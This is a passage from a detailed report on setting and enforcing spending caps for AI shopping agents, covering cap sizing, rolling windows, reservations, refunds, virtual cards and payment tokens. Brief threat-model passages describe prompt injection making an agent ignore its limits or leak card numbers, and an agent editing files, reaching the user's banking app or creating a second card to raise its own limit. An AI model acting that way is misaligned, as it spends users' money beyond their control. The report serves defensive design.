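| Software around the model | Amount, merchant and often items; total of purchases made through it | Yes, unless the agent has another way to pay | Yes, if it can edit the software or settings |
| Wallet | Amount and merchant, sometimes items; total of its own payments | Yes, by withholding the payment token | Only if it can reach the user's settings |
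| Merchant | Amount and items; only its own sales | Yes | Usually not |
| Card network | Amount, merchant and any limits attached to the agent's token; possibly the token's running total | Yes | Only if it can reach the user's settings |
| Issuer | Amount, merchant and the card's running total; seldom items | Yes | Only if it can reach the user's settings |

Written instructions are the easiest limit to apply but the weakest, because the agent reads them as text and prompt injection can make it ignore them. Asking the agent to confirm its own purchase adds little protection. Wang and Saxena describe a similar arrangement at tastytrade, a US broker, where an agent must request a trial run before it places an order. The same agent then uses the result to place the order within 60 seconds, so no one else checks it.

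Software around the model can apply fixed rules to every payment request, but it works only if the agent cannot pay without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* recommends keeping payment credentials out of the text the model reads. With Robinhood's agent card, however, the agent fetches the card number and enters it at the merchant's checkout, so a cap in the surrounding software would not control where the number goes next. The card's monthly limit would still apply. Robinhood also supports coding agents such as Claude Code, which can edit files on the user's computer. If a cap is stored in one of those files, the agent may be able to change it.

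Merchants are well placed to check the items. Under AP2, the merchant compares the cart with the user's conditions, while the wallet (the "credential provider") and, where it takes part, the card network check the payment. All of them must use fixed code for these checks, even if they use AI for other tasks. But a merchant is a poor choice to enforce the budget, because it cannot see purchases made elsewhere and it profits from the sale, so a dishonest one would approve the cart regardless.

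Card networks and issuers can stop a payment even if the agent and the merchant both try to complete it. Denton argues that payment systems are a good place to control AI agents in general, because a few large firms handle most payments and can monitor and block them. His suggestions include registering wallets controlled by agents, capping their payments and flagging unusual activity for review.

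An issuer can enforce the limit only if it can tell which payments come from the agent. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US credit-card issuer by purchase volume, has been blocking agents that use card details supplied by customers. Executives at other large banks told the Wall Street Journal that spotting bots is "difficult-to-impossible". If the agent uses the customer's ordinary card number, the issuer may mistake its payment for the customer's own and apply only the card's normal limits. A separate virtual card or payment token solves this, since any charge on it comes from the agent or from someone who has stolen it.

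An issuer still cannot see what the agent spends on cards from other banks. Dividing the total limit, which is the SEC's method for brokers that check orders separately at each exchange, would work here. A user who wants to cap spending at $300 a month across three cards can set a $100 limit on each. As with brokers, this would block some purchases that the $300 total would allow.

The issuer or card network should therefore enforce the amount limit, on a card or token that only the agent uses, and the user should choose the amount. Robinhood's card comes close to this. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets Customers Use AI Agents for Trades and Card Payments* reported that the card's announcement promised a spending limit "that only you control". The agent can read the card's settings and purchase history, while the user edits the settings in Robinhood's banking app. But an agent that can operate the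 user's phone might reach that app too. A fingerprint check before any increase would make it harder for the agent to raise its own limit.

### The case against strict separation

Enforcing the limit entirely outside the agent also has drawbacks. An issuer cannot know that the user would have paid $157.20 for the shoes, or that the $135 pair is in a child's size. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of AI agents in commerce, calls it a key challenge to verify that a payment matches what the agent intended. The agent may reason correctly and still send the wrong payment, for example because of a unit-conversion mistake. An outside cap catches such errors only when they push the amount over the cap.

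Card networks are trying to close this gap by attaching a record of the user's wishes to the token. The record is accurate only if the agent understood the request. Under AP2, the agent drafts the mandate and the user signs it, so a user who signs without reading can approve the agent's mistake.

The broker rule has an exception that lets a customer that is itself a broker run some of the regulatory checks if it is better informed, but never the checks on credit and capital thresholds. The SEC's staff allow this only if that customer is not trading for its own account, according to National Law Review. A similar exception for purchases would let the agent, or a second AI model that can read the conversation, judge whether an item suits the user, while the issuer or card network would still enforce the spending caps.

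*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* gives a reason to limit what an agent may do as well as check its confidence. The agent can be confident and wrong, for instance when it takes an ambiguous request as permission to buy.

Telling the agent its limit lets it avoid purchases that the issuer would decline, or ask the user for more money early. But a manipulated agent could reveal the limit to a seller. A provider could reduce this risk by telling the agent only the budget for the current purchase, not the monthly total.

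## Choosing the per-purchase cap and the total cap

A card issuer can enforce a $300 monthly cap, but the user has to decide whether $300 is the right amount. The user can start from normal activity, as a broker does when setting a customer's threshold. After listing the expected purchases, the user can set a per-purchase cap and daily and monthly totals, and choose when the totals reset. If several agents share the money, the user can divide the totals among them. Later, the user can check how much of each cap the agents use.

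### From expected purchases to caps

Suppose a small firm wants an agent to buy its office supplies. Its card statements suggest a typical month like this:

| Purchase | Orders a month | Price per order, with delivery and tax | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and snacks | 12 | $18 to $30 | $300 |
| Stationery | 8 | $25 to $45 | $280 |
| Cables and small parts | 4 | $40 to $48 | $180 |
| Printer toner | 1 | $120 | $120 |

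The per-purchase cap should be slightly above the largest routine order. A cap of $50 allows 24 of the 25 orders. A cap at the average order price, about $35, would block all the cables and much of the stationery. A cap of $125 would also allow the monthly toner order, but a single mistaken order could then cost $125 instead of $50. The firm would do better to buy the toner itself or approve it separately.

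A per-purchase cap doesn't limit how many purchases an agent makes. A second review titled *SoK*, on blockchain payments between agents, notes that a series of valid payments can exceed what the user intended through repetition, splitting or timing. For example, a seller who wants $180 can stay under the cap by asking for four payments of $45.

The firm therefore needs total caps too. Without the toner, it expects to spend $760 a month, so a monthly cap of $1,000 leaves $240 for price rises and busy periods. If the busiest day normally has four orders totaling $170, a daily cap of $200 is enough. Neither cap works well alone, because a $200 daily cap would allow $6,000 in 30 days, and a faulty agent could reach a $1,000 monthly cap in one afternoon with twenty $50 orders.

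A firm can also cap the number of purchases. Agent mandates on the payment platform Dakota can limit both the amount and the number of payments, per payee and across all payees, according to its *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)*. A limit of five orders a day would suit this firm, whose busiest day has four.

### The most an agent can spend before someone notices

The total cap limits how much a faulty or manipulated agent can spend before the user notices and revokes its access. The per-purchase cap does little to limit this loss, because an agent that cannot spend $200 at once can make four $50 purchases.

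Suppose the daily cap is $200 and resets at midnight. The agent starts buying the wrong things at 11 p.m. on a Monday, and nobody notices until 11 p.m. on Thursday. It spends $200 in the last hour of Monday and another $200 on each of the next three days before the firm blocks its card. The firm loses $800 because those 72 hours fall on four calendar days.

With a rolling 24-hour window, the software adds up the agent's spending over the previous 24 hours each time it tries to buy something. If the agent spends $200 at 11 p.m. on Monday, it cannot spend again until 11 p.m. on Tuesday. If it spends another $200 then, it must wait until 11 p.m. on Wednesday. The firm blocks the card just as the next $200 would become available, so the loss is at most $600.

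Let D be the daily cap and n the number of days until the user revokes access, rounded up. The agent can spend at most n × D with a rolling window and (n + 1) × D with a midnight reset. The monthly cap may lower these figures when detection takes longer, but a cap that resets on the first of the month has the same weakness as one that resets at midnight. An agent that goes wrong five days before the end of a month can spend $1,000 before the month ends and another $1,000 in the first five days of the next.

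The table shows the maximum loss for the firm's caps of $200 a day and $1,000 a month, assuming the agent had spent nothing beforehand.

| Time until the user revokes access | Caps reset at midnight and on the first of the month | Rolling windows of 24 hours and 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $400 | $200 |
| 24 hours | $400 | $200 |
| 72 hours | $800 | $600 |
| 7 days | $1,600 | $1,000 |
| 30 days | $2,000 | $1,000 |

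The figures are correct only if the running total is accurate and covers every card the agent can use, and issuers' totals can lag behind purchases. The figures also leave out refunds, which may reduce the loss later.

A rolling window is safer than a scheduled reset but harder for people to follow. A user can remember that $200 becomes available every midnight, but the amount left under a rolling window depends on the time of each earlier purchase. sbo3l's *Multi-scope budget*, the documentation for a small software project, describes a choice between the two.

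Budgets can also refill continuously. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) uses such a budget to limit an agent's permissions, and the same rule could limit spending. The agent could spend up to a fixed maximum at once, and the budget would then refill at a steady rate. With a maximum of $200 and a refill of $200 a day, the agent could spend $800 in 72 hours, the original $200 plus three days of refills. Lowering both figures to $150 would cut this to $600, but the budget would no longer cover the firm's busiest day.

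Users can also calculate the cap from the largest loss they can accept. If the firm can afford to lose $400 and checks its purchases every three days, a rolling daily cap should be no more than about $133. That is below the $170 it spends on a busy day, so the firm would have to check every two days instead. A $170 cap would then limit the loss to $340.

Overruns can last for days. Khan's *Token Budgets* (2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of AI agents running up unexpected charges for AI model use. One coding agent user spent $235 in four days, and the largest reported loss was about $2,150. Khan searched for failures, so the cases don't show how often overruns happen, and none of the charges were for shopping.

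Without a shared total cap, the maximum spend grows with the number of agents. Ten agents, each with its own $200 daily cap, can together spend up to $8,000 in 72 hours if the caps reset at midnight, or $6,000 if they use rolling windows. *SPOQ* (2026), a paper on teams of coding agents, reports that one runaway agent ran up about $15 in model charges before anyone noticed, and estimates that ten or more running at once could exceed $100 an hour.

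### Why a credit limit is not a budget

Repayment frees up a credit limit, but it does not change a budget, which counts what the agent has spent. A prepaid balance holds money the user has already paid in, and it runs out unless the user adds more.

Suppose each arrangement is set at $1,000, and a faulty agent spends as much as it can for three calendar months:

| Arrangement | Most the agent can spend in three months |
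|---|---|
| Prepaid balance without top-ups | $1,000 |
| Prepaid balance that refills automatically when empty | No fixed limit |
| Credit line that the user never repays | $1,000, plus interest owed |
| Credit line that the user repays on the first of each month | $3,000 |
| Credit line that the user repays every week | $13,000 |
| Monthly budget | $3,000 |

Under a credit line, the users who repay most reliably can lose the most, because each repayment refills the line. If the bank collects repayments automatically, the line refills even if the user has not looked at the statement. A monthly budget allows $3,000 whether or not the user repays.

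A credit line can also block good purchases. If the user's own shopping has used $950 of a $1,000 credit line, the issuer will decline the agent's $60 order even if the agent has spent nothing that month. An agent's card can have both a credit line and a spending cap, in which case the issuer declines any charge that would exceed either one.

A prepaid balance suits a single task with a known cost, such as a $400 trip, because the agent cannot spend more than the user has paid in. For regular purchases, the user must either keep adding money or turn on automatic top-ups, which remove the limit unless they are also capped.

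### Purchases that happen at the same time

A total cap can fail even if the amount is well chosen. Suppose an agent has $200 left and sends five $150 requests at once. The budget software approves any request that the remaining balance covers. If it checks all five before subtracting any payment, the agent spends $750.

This can happen by accident when an agent works on several parts of a task at once or several agents share a budget. The developer of a new payment tool for agents acknowledged in a Hugging Face forum post, *Give your AI Agents real credit cards*, that two simultaneous requests could both pass the tool's budget check.

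Khan tested the problem with three agents that shared a budget. The real amounts were fractions of a cent; multiplied by 100,000, the cap was $60 and each request cost $23. Without protection, all three requests went through in each of 30 trials, for a total of $69 per trial. When the software locked the budget during each check and set money aside before the request, none of the 30 trials went over the cap. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they demonstrate the fault and the remedy but do not measure how often the fault would occur in practice.

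The remedy is for the software to reserve the money by checking the balance and subtracting the amount in one step that no other request can interrupt. If five $150 requests arrive with $200 left, the first takes the balance to $50, and the software refuses the other four. The software records the reserved amount as spent if the payment goes through and returns it to the balance if the payment definitely fails.

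Looking up the balance before a purchase does not protect the money. Dakota warns that another payment can use up the remaining budget in between. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running AI agents that therefore separates a preliminary check, which rejects requests that are clearly too large, from a reservation, which holds the amount. *Provable Authority* (2026) also makes payment depend on the reservation. In its example of an agent paying a $3,800 invoice, the system reserves the money and then issues a single-use payment authorization tied to that reservation.

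A budget must therefore count payments in progress as well as completed ones. *APEX* (2026), a system for agents that buy online services, calculates the day's spending from payments that have settled or whose payment token the agent has used. A total based only on these records would miss a payment that the system has approved but not yet recorded as used. Counting every approval can overstate spending, because failed payments use up the budget unless the software restores the amount. *ActWithin* (2026) points out that Google's AP2 counts approvals and presented mandates, so software that counts successful payments must reconcile the two totals.

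Reservations prevent overspending but do not ensure that the most important purchases get the money. If an unnecessary $150 order arrives just before an urgent one, the money goes to the unnecessary order. The user can keep a separate budget for urgent purchases, though this leaves some of the money unused.

### Retries and unclear outcomes

Reservations alone do not prevent an agent from paying twice for the same thing, because the second payment may also fit within the budget. An idempotency key solves this. The agent's software attaches the same key to every attempt at one purchase, and if the payment system has already received that key, it returns the earlier result instead of charging again.

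In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) reproduced a double payment in the Machine Payments Protocol, which lets software pay for online services. A server accepted a payment but failed to deliver the service. A simple retry led to a second payment, whereas a retry with the original payment credential did not. They also found that the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, requires idempotency keys in its main web interface, but the schema for its other interface allows agents to leave them out.

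An idempotency key prevents duplicate purchases only if it identifies the purchase, not the attempt. An agent that makes up a new key for each retry gets no protection, so the surrounding software should create the key. The open-source tool in runcycles' *Cycles AP2 Guard* (2026) derives keys from the user's mandate and rejects a request that reuses a key with a different amount or checkout. For unattended purchases, all checkouts under one open mandate share a key. This prevents duplicate purchases, but it would also block later purchases under a mandate that the user meant to cover several.

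Sometimes the software cannot tell whether a payment went through because the reply never arrived. If it returns the money to the budget after a few minutes, total spending can exceed the cap. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget of two payments, one for each of two agents. The first agent pays. The second sends its payment but gets no reply, so the software treats the payment as failed and returns the allowance. The first agent uses that allowance to pay again, and then the delayed payment completes, so the user has paid three times.

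Under Zhu and Wang's rule, the software keeps the amount reserved until there is proof that the payment succeeded or failed. If proof never comes, it can permanently count the amount as spent, which leaves the agent with less to spend but keeps it within the cap. Their system stayed within budget in simulated crashes, lost messages and late payments, though they did not test it on a live payment service. *Agent libOS* applies a similar rule to computing resources, counting the maximum amount as used when the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists.

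This is an example of a fail-closed rule, under which the software refuses a payment whenever it cannot confirm that enough money is left. Dakota's system shows a question mark and blocks further payments if it cannot add up the earlier ones. The drawback is that a single lost reply can delay good purchases. An agent with a $200 daily cap and one unresolved $150 payment has only $50 left until someone checks the card account. This is usually better than overspending, since the delayed purchases can go ahead once the payment is resolved.

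### Refunds, cancellations and scheduled payments

When a merchant cancels an order before taking the money, the software should release the reservation only after the issuer confirms that it has released its own hold. A dishonest seller could send a false cancellation notice telling the agent to order again, and an agent that acted on it could pay twice.

A budget should include a refund only after the money arrives. Dakota's card system records a refund as a new transaction and shows separately whether the money has reached the customer, because the refund record alone does not prove that it has. The budget should also credit the refund to the month of the original purchase. If an agent with a $300 monthly cap buys $135 shoes in October and the refund arrives in November, adding it to November's budget would allow $435 of new purchases that month.

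Adding a refund back to the cap in the same month as the purchase is reasonable if the cap is meant to limit the user's net cost. But an agent could then buy and return things indefinitely, paying return postage each time. A limit on the number of purchases would stop this, as long as returned purchases still count toward it.

The final charge may also be higher than the reservation, as with some hotel bills. The software should record the full amount even if it takes the total over the cap, and in that case refuse further purchases until the next period. For hotels and similar merchants, it can reserve extra and release the unused amount once the charge clears.

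A scheduled payment reduces the remaining budget before the money leaves the account. Dakota counts each payment against the budget of the month in which it falls due, so a payment due next month does not reduce this month's budget. In the documentation's example, an agent with a cap of 20,000 has paid 4,500 this month and scheduled another 1,000, which leaves 14,500. An agent that ignored the scheduled payment could promise the same 1,000 to someone else, and the shortage would show up only when the system blocked a payment on its due date.

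A $15 monthly subscription with a one-year minimum fits under a $50 per-purchase cap but commits the user to paying $180. The software should therefore compare the whole commitment with the per-purchase cap and reserve each instalment in the month it falls due.

### Dividing a total among several agents

A firm with several agents can give each a fixed share of the total or let them all draw on one shared budget. Giving each agent a limit is not enough. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for proving that an agent may act for someone, each credential can carry a budget, but this only sets the most that credential allows, and the software that runs the agents has to add up the spending. If ten agents each hold a credential for $200, nothing in the credentials keeps their combined spending below $2,000.

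Brokers have also multiplied a customer's limit without realizing it. FINRA's *Market Access Controls*, inspection findings from 2017, lists ways this happened, such as opening several accounts or issuing several user IDs for the same customer. At one firm, individual trader IDs at an affiliate each had hundreds of millions of dollars of buying power, for a total of several billion.

Fixed shares are safe if the software subtracts each share from the total. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for AI agents, takes a new agent's limit from the remaining budget of the agent above it, so the whole group cannot exceed the original limit. This protection can fail if the software accepts negative amounts, as an early version of *Concordat*, software for coordinating AI agents, did (*Concordat* (2026)). If an agent with $200 allocated -$50 to another agent, its own budget rose to $250. The developers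 fixed this in the next version.

Equal shares can be too small to use. The office-supplies firm's $200 daily cap, divided among ten agents, gives each $20, which is less than most of the firm's orders cost. In Khan's experiment, the software divided the $60 budget equally, giving each agent $20, but it tried to reserve $31 per request and so refused all three. With a $100 budget, each agent had $33 and all three requests went through, for $69 in total.

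A shared budget avoids this, because any agent can use whatever is left. But one faulty agent could use up the whole $200 and stop the other nine from buying anything. The firm can combine the two methods by capping each agent at $80 a day and all of them together at $200. The individual caps add up to $800, which is safe as long as the software, like sbo3l's, checks both caps in one step and refuses any purchase that would exceed either.

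A shared budget requires every agent to check the same running total before it pays. Zhu and Wang prove that agents that lose contact with one another can keep spending safely only from shares the software set aside for each one beforehand. Card purchases rarely have this problem because the issuer approves each charge centrally, but it matters more when agents use cards from different banks.

### Checking whether the caps fit

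Caps that are too low block good purchases. In Khan's test of a shared budget on a working agent system, one of the few sources of figures on refusals, the software allowed 22 of 40 tasks and refused 18 under a 5-cent cap. Running all 40 would have cost about 7.3 cents, so some refusals were unavoidable. But the software stopped after spending just over 4 cents because it reserved more than five times each task's actual cost. The remaining money would have covered about five more tasks. The tasks were calls to an AI model, whose cost is hard to predict. At a shop checkout, the agent normally knows the total, so the software can reserve a more accurate amount.

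A user who has to raise a cap every week may eventually set it at $10,000 to avoid more refusals, which leaves less protection than a well-chosen cap of $1,500. Even a temporary increase can become permanent, as it did at some brokers, so it should expire automatically. Better still, the user can approve a single purchase without raising the cap. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* does this with a recorded top-up that covers only the approved requests. The firm could add $120 for its toner in the same way and keep its usual caps.

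When a user raises a cap, the software should keep counting earlier spending, as Dakota's mandates do. If an agent has spent $900 of a $1,000 monthly cap and the user raises the cap to $1,200, the agent can spend another $300. Firms can also require a second person to approve changes. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* describes a setup with this requirement, in which each agent has its own limit and payment record, much like a corporate card.

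Users are less likely to notice caps that are too high, as Merrill Lynch's were, because they cause few refusals. But a lack of refusals does not prove that a cap is too high, since a well-chosen cap meant for rare accidents may refuse nothing for a year. Comparing the cap with the highest normal spending is more useful, and FINRA recommends that brokers review their thresholds this way. If the office-supplies agent never spends more than $400 a month, the firm can lower its $1,000 cap to $500 without affecting its usual purchases.

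The firm should consider each cap separately, since they limit different losses. With midnight resets, raising the daily cap from $200 to $250 increases the most the agent can spend in 72 hours from $800 to $1,000. Raising the per-purchase cap from $50 to $75 leaves that figure unchanged but increases the largest possible loss on a single purchase by $25. If most refused orders are good ones slightly over $50, the firm can raise the per-purchase cap and keep the daily one.

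Warnings before the limit give the user time to act. *SPOQ* recommends issuing a warning when agents have used 80% of their budget for model charges, slowing their work at 90% and stopping it at 100%. An 80% warning on the firm's monthly cap would come at $800, slightly above its normal spending of $760. A warning on the 28th would probably mean a busy month, but one on the 9th would be a good reason to check what the agent has been buying.

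## Enforcing limits with virtual cards and restricted wallets

The office-supplies firm's caps of $50 per purchase, $200 a day and $1,000 a month only help if the agent cannot get around them. For card payments, the firm can set these caps on a virtual card that only the agent uses. The issuer checks each charge against the caps when the merchant requests approval, but the merchant may later collect more than the approved amount.

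### How an issuer checks a charge

Stripe Issuing lets firms create their own cards. In an example in Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, an agent spends $99 at a shop called Acme Supplies. The authorization request contains the amount, the merchant's name, city and country, and a code for its type of business, but it does not list the items.

According to its *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe first checks that the firm's balance covers the charge, the card is active and the card's settings allow the purchase. It converts foreign amounts into the card's currency before comparing them with the limits. If any check fails, Stripe declines the charge.

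If the checks succeed, Stripe can ask the firm's server to approve or decline the charge. It sends any labels the firm attached to the card, such as the agent's name, the order number and the expected merchant, so the server can compare the charge with the order. The server has two seconds to answer. If it doesn't answer in time, Stripe approves or declines according to a setting the firm chose, and a firm with purchasing agents should choose "decline". A firm without such a server relies on Stripe's checks alone. Once the charge is approved, Stripe sets aside $99 of the firm's balance.

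### Settings, defaults and delays

Firms can limit each charge and the total per day, week or month, according to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*. They can also restrict a card to certain merchant categories or countries. Settings for individual merchants are still in a private trial.

A spending limit on one category does not block purchases in others. A card with a $40 weekly limit on fast food can still pay for a flight unless the firm also restricts which categories the card can be used for.

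Stripe limits a new card to $500 a day if the firm sets no spending limit, and it limits each charge to $10,000 whatever the firm's settings. Firms can ask Stripe to remove both limits. The $500 default would allow $15,000 in 30 days, about 20 times what the office-supplies agent normally spends. As Stripe describes it, this default covers only cards without a spending limit, so a firm that sets a per-purchase cap should add a total cap too.

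Default limits vary widely, even within one company. Stripe's help page *Treasury*, which covers a different card product, lists US defaults of $30,000 per transaction and $30,000 per day. Airwallex, a payments company, applies a default limit to cards when the customer hasn't set one, and it also has a maximum that customers cannot exceed.

Stripe's running total of spending can be up to 30 seconds behind. Suppose a faulty agent with a $200 daily limit places a $50 order every five seconds, and each order takes the full 30 seconds to reach the total. Stripe would approve nine orders, worth $450, before declining the tenth. The firm can prevent this by keeping its own total on its server and reserving money before it approves each charge.

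Stripe's daily total resets at midnight UTC, which is 4 p.m. in California in winter, so an agent there could spend two days' allowance in one afternoon. Stripe's guide for agents calls the periods "rolling", but the settings page says they start at midnight UTC, so a firm should plan for a possible loss of two days' allowance.

Some issuers also limit the number of purchases. In *Velocity controls*, Cross River, a US bank that issues cards for other companies, gives the example of five transactions a day regardless of amount. The bank also offers lifetime limits. A card with a $500 daily limit and a $1,000 lifetime limit stops working once total spending reaches $1,000, which suits a task with a known budget.

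### How a charge can exceed the limit

Merchants normally collect the money within 24 hours of approval, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days, according to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*. Stripe does not apply spending limits when the merchant collects, and it lets the merchant collect on an approved charge even if the firm has since deactivated the card. Blocking an agent's card therefore prevents new purchases, but a hotel the agent has already booked can still collect its final bill.

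Card network rules let some merchants collect more than the issuer approved. If a restaurant gets approval for $50 and the diner adds a 20% tip, the final charge is $60, even on a card with a $50 cap. Airwallex's *Handle Overcaptures* lists the permitted differences, which the company must honor:

| Type of merchant | Permitted excess | Most that a $100 approval can become |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, bars, taxis, hairdressers and spas | 20% | $120 |
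| Hotels and cruise lines | 15% | $115 |
| Car rental | 15% or $75, whichever is greater | $175 |
| Other purchases made remotely by the cardholder | 15% | $115 |

The last row matters most for shopping agents. A merchant that does not yet know the delivery and tax on the $140 shoes may request approval for $140 and later collect $157.20, about 12% more. A $150 cap would not stop this charge. To keep the final amount under $150, the user would have to set the cap at $130, but this would block the $135 pair at a merchant that requests the full price at once.

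Visa's *Processing Split-Shipment Card-Absent Transactions* (2020) applies the same 15% tolerance to orders that ship in parts. In its example, a customer places a $100 order, and the merchant collects $70 for the first parcel and $40 for the second without needing new approval for the extra $10. If the final amount is $120, Visa tells the merchant to collect $100 and request approval for another $20, and the card's limits apply to that second request.

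Hotels can also request extra approvals during a stay. In Stripe's example, a hotel gets approval for $100 and later asks for another $20 for room service. The firm can decline the $20 without affecting the original $100.

At a fuel pump, the issuer has to approve or decline the purchase before the total is known. The pump sends a $1 request, and Stripe sets aside $100 by default. Some pumps accept a lower maximum, such as $50, from the firm's server. At the others, the firm must accept the standard amount or decline the purchase.

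Exchange rates can change between approval and collection. If an agent buys something for €120 when a euro costs $1.10, the issuer approves $132. If the rate is $1.13 when the merchant collects, the charge is $135.60. Leaving a small margin below the cap allows for such increases.

A merchant can collect a charge even after the issuer has declined it. HCB, which runs a card program on Stripe's system, calls this a "force capture" in *Card transactions*. HCB also cannot reject a merchant's excess charge, which may push a customer's balance below zero. It can only dispute the charge afterwards. In rare cases, the card network approves a charge itself because Stripe's system did not answer in time. Stripe tells firms to treat such charges as approved even if Stripe had declined them.

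A subscription can begin without a charge, since a merchant offering a free trial may send a zero-dollar request to check that the card works. Stripe approves these requests by default if they pass basic security checks. The card's limits apply once paid charges start, but its expiry date may not stop them, because Stripe permits recurring charges on expired cards. The firm has to cancel the card or deactivate the cardholder to end them.

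Mastercard has begun to address the gap between approval and collection. Its Clearing Controls for virtual cards can recheck the amount and merchant category at clearing and block a charge that breaks the rules before the banks settle, according to Mastercard's *Simple connections, smarter controls*. Mastercard (2026) announced in July that Citi already had the controls in operation and would probably be the first to offer them worldwide, later that year. They are for business payments, so consumers cannot assume that an agent's card has them. A strict check would also reject legitimate tips and delivery charges, so firms have to leave room for them.

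A firm can catch the remaining cases by comparing each final charge with the approved amount. In Stripe's example, a supplier gets approval for $75 but collects $92. Software can flag the $17 difference, and the firm has 110 days after clearing to dispute it.

### One card per agent, merchant or purchase

The office-supplies firm could give its agent one card for everything, a card for each supplier or a new card for each order. The table compares these options, assuming that a thief gets a card number. It leaves out the permitted excess charges.

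| Design | What a thief could spend | Work for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| One card per agent | Up to $200 a day at any merchant the card allows | One card to set up |
| One card per merchant, with $200 a month each for five suppliers | Up to $200 a month, at one supplier | Five cards, and a new one for each new supplier |
| One card per purchase, such as a $45 order | Up to $45, once, before the agent uses the card | About 24 cards a month, which software has to create |

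Giving the agent a separate card for each supplier helps most when it buys regularly from a few of them. If one supplier's records leak, the firm can cancel that card and keep using the others. But if each card had a $200 limit, the firm could not buy its usual $300 of coffee and snacks from one supplier. It would have to raise that card's limit to $300 and lower the others to keep the same total.

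Using a new card for each purchase limits theft the most but creates problems with late or split orders. In Visa's $120 example, the merchant's second request for $20 would fail on a card that closes after one approval. In its guidance, Visa also tells merchants to cancel an approval when goods do not ship within seven days and to request a new one later. That new request would fail on a single-use card, so the agent would need another card for back-ordered goods.

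Single-use cards also need a shared spending limit, because each new card gives the agent more to spend. Stripe lets a firm set one limit across all of a cardholder's cards, so the firm could register the agent as a single cardholder with a $1,000 monthly limit. Limits on a Stripe card carry over to its replacements, so the agent cannot reset its budget by replacing a card.

Ramp, a corporate card provider, uses a similar arrangement. According to Ramp's *Agent Cards*, each purchase gets a new card number that works at one merchant, up to the requested amount. The number expires after the first approval or after 12 hours, whichever comes first. Each card draws on a fund, a budget the firm has set up in Ramp.

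In Ramp's *Payments*, the agent uses the funds, limits and approval rules of the employee who connected it and needs no identity of its own. This saves work, but if the employee has a $5,000 travel fund, the agent may be able to use it too. A firm that wants a smaller cap for the agent can create a separate fund and give it access only to that one.

### What changes when the agent sees the card number

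An agent that shops through an ordinary website has to enter a card number, expiry date and security code. It can leak them by typing them into a fake checkout page or leaving them in a log. A seller can also try to get them through prompt injection. Anyone who gets the details can try to pay without the agent, and only the issuer's limits would then apply.

The possible loss depends on how the card is set up. A thief could keep buying with a reusable card until someone blocks it. With a single-use card restricted to one merchant, the thief would have to buy from that merchant, within the $45 limit, before the agent does. If the single-use card had no merchant restriction, the thief could spend the $45 anywhere.

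Creating the card just before payment gives a thief less time to use it. The firm can also keep the card details from the AI model by having separate software type them into the checkout page. That software has to confirm the website's address first, or it could fill in a fake page just as the agent might.

An agent that can create cards or change their settings poses a larger risk than one that only holds a card number. Stripe lets firms connect an AI agent that creates cardholders and cards, and its guide suggests that agents also watch spending, freeze suspicious cards and adjust limits. These functions are useful, but firms should give them to software separate from the purchasing agent, which could be manipulated into creating a second card for itself.

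### Agent cards on offer in 2026

Several companies sold cards for AI agents by the second half of 2026. They describe the limits a buyer can set, but not how well those limits work in practice. Mercury, which provides banking services to businesses, requires a person to create each agent's card and does not let the agent raise its own limit, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*. Mercury's chief executive said customers had already been giving agents the company's ordinary virtual cards.

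Meow's *Corporate Cards for AI Agents* (2026) describes cards that a person or an agent can create. Oobit, a payments company, gives each agent its own card and promises limits that nobody can override, according to The Paypers' *Oobit launches programmable cards for AI agents*.

| Product | Limits on offer | Who approves each purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe Issuing for agents | Per charge and per period, merchant categories, single use | The firm's software, if it has set this up |
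| Ramp Agent Cards | One merchant, the requested amount, one approval or 12 hours, within a fund | Depends on the fund's approval rules |
| Mercury Agent Cards | Budget, merchants and categories | Nobody, if the purchase is within the rules |
| Meow agent-issued cards | Limits per card, merchant categories, single use, time limits | Depends on the customer's settings |
| Oobit Agent Cards | Spending limits, merchant categories, hard caps | Nobody, if the purchase is within the rules |

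Oobit's *Software is the new employee. Now it has a corporate card* argues that existing cards assume a human holder and an employee waiting to approve purchases. This is a fair criticism of approval steps, but the limits on agent cards are mostly the same as on other company cards. Meow likewise says its cards work the same way whether a person or an agent creates them.

Consumers have fewer choices. One is Robinhood's agent card. Another is Stripe's wallet for agents, which gives the agent a one-time card or token through Link, Stripe's payment service for shoppers. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* explains that the user must approve each request, and that user-set limits are planned but not yet available.

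### Tokens from the payment processor

A merchant's payment processor can also enforce a limit by issuing a token that works for only one purchase. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the agent provider sends the card details and a set of restrictions to the processor after the user approves a cart. The processor returns a token, which the merchant uses to charge the card.

The sample request in Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* is for a token that allows one payment of up to US$100, for one checkout at one merchant, before a set expiry time. The payment company Adyen requires the same restrictions in its version. A thief could do little with such a token, but a dishonest merchant could charge up to the maximum, so the agent provider should set that maximum to the cart's total, not the user's larger budget.

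These tokens do not cap an agent's total spending. Each merchant uses its own processor, so no single processor necessarily sees all of an agent's tokens. In OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, refunds and card disputes also stay with the merchant and its processor.

Stripe lets firms combine the two methods by creating a token from a card they have issued to the agent, so that the token limits a single purchase and the card limits total spending. Card networks also issue their own tokens, which can carry a signed record of the user's wishes.

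### Stablecoin wallets and x402

Some agents buy data or computing power from other software for a cent or less per request. Cards work poorly for these payments because the fixed fee on a card charge can be larger than the price. x402, an open standard introduced by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in 2025, handles such payments with stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar.

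The agent's software requests the service. The seller's server replies with 402, the web's standard code for "payment required", along with the price and payment details. The software signs a payment for that amount and resends the request with the signed payment attached. The seller, or a service acting for it, verifies the signature and submits the payment to a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain.

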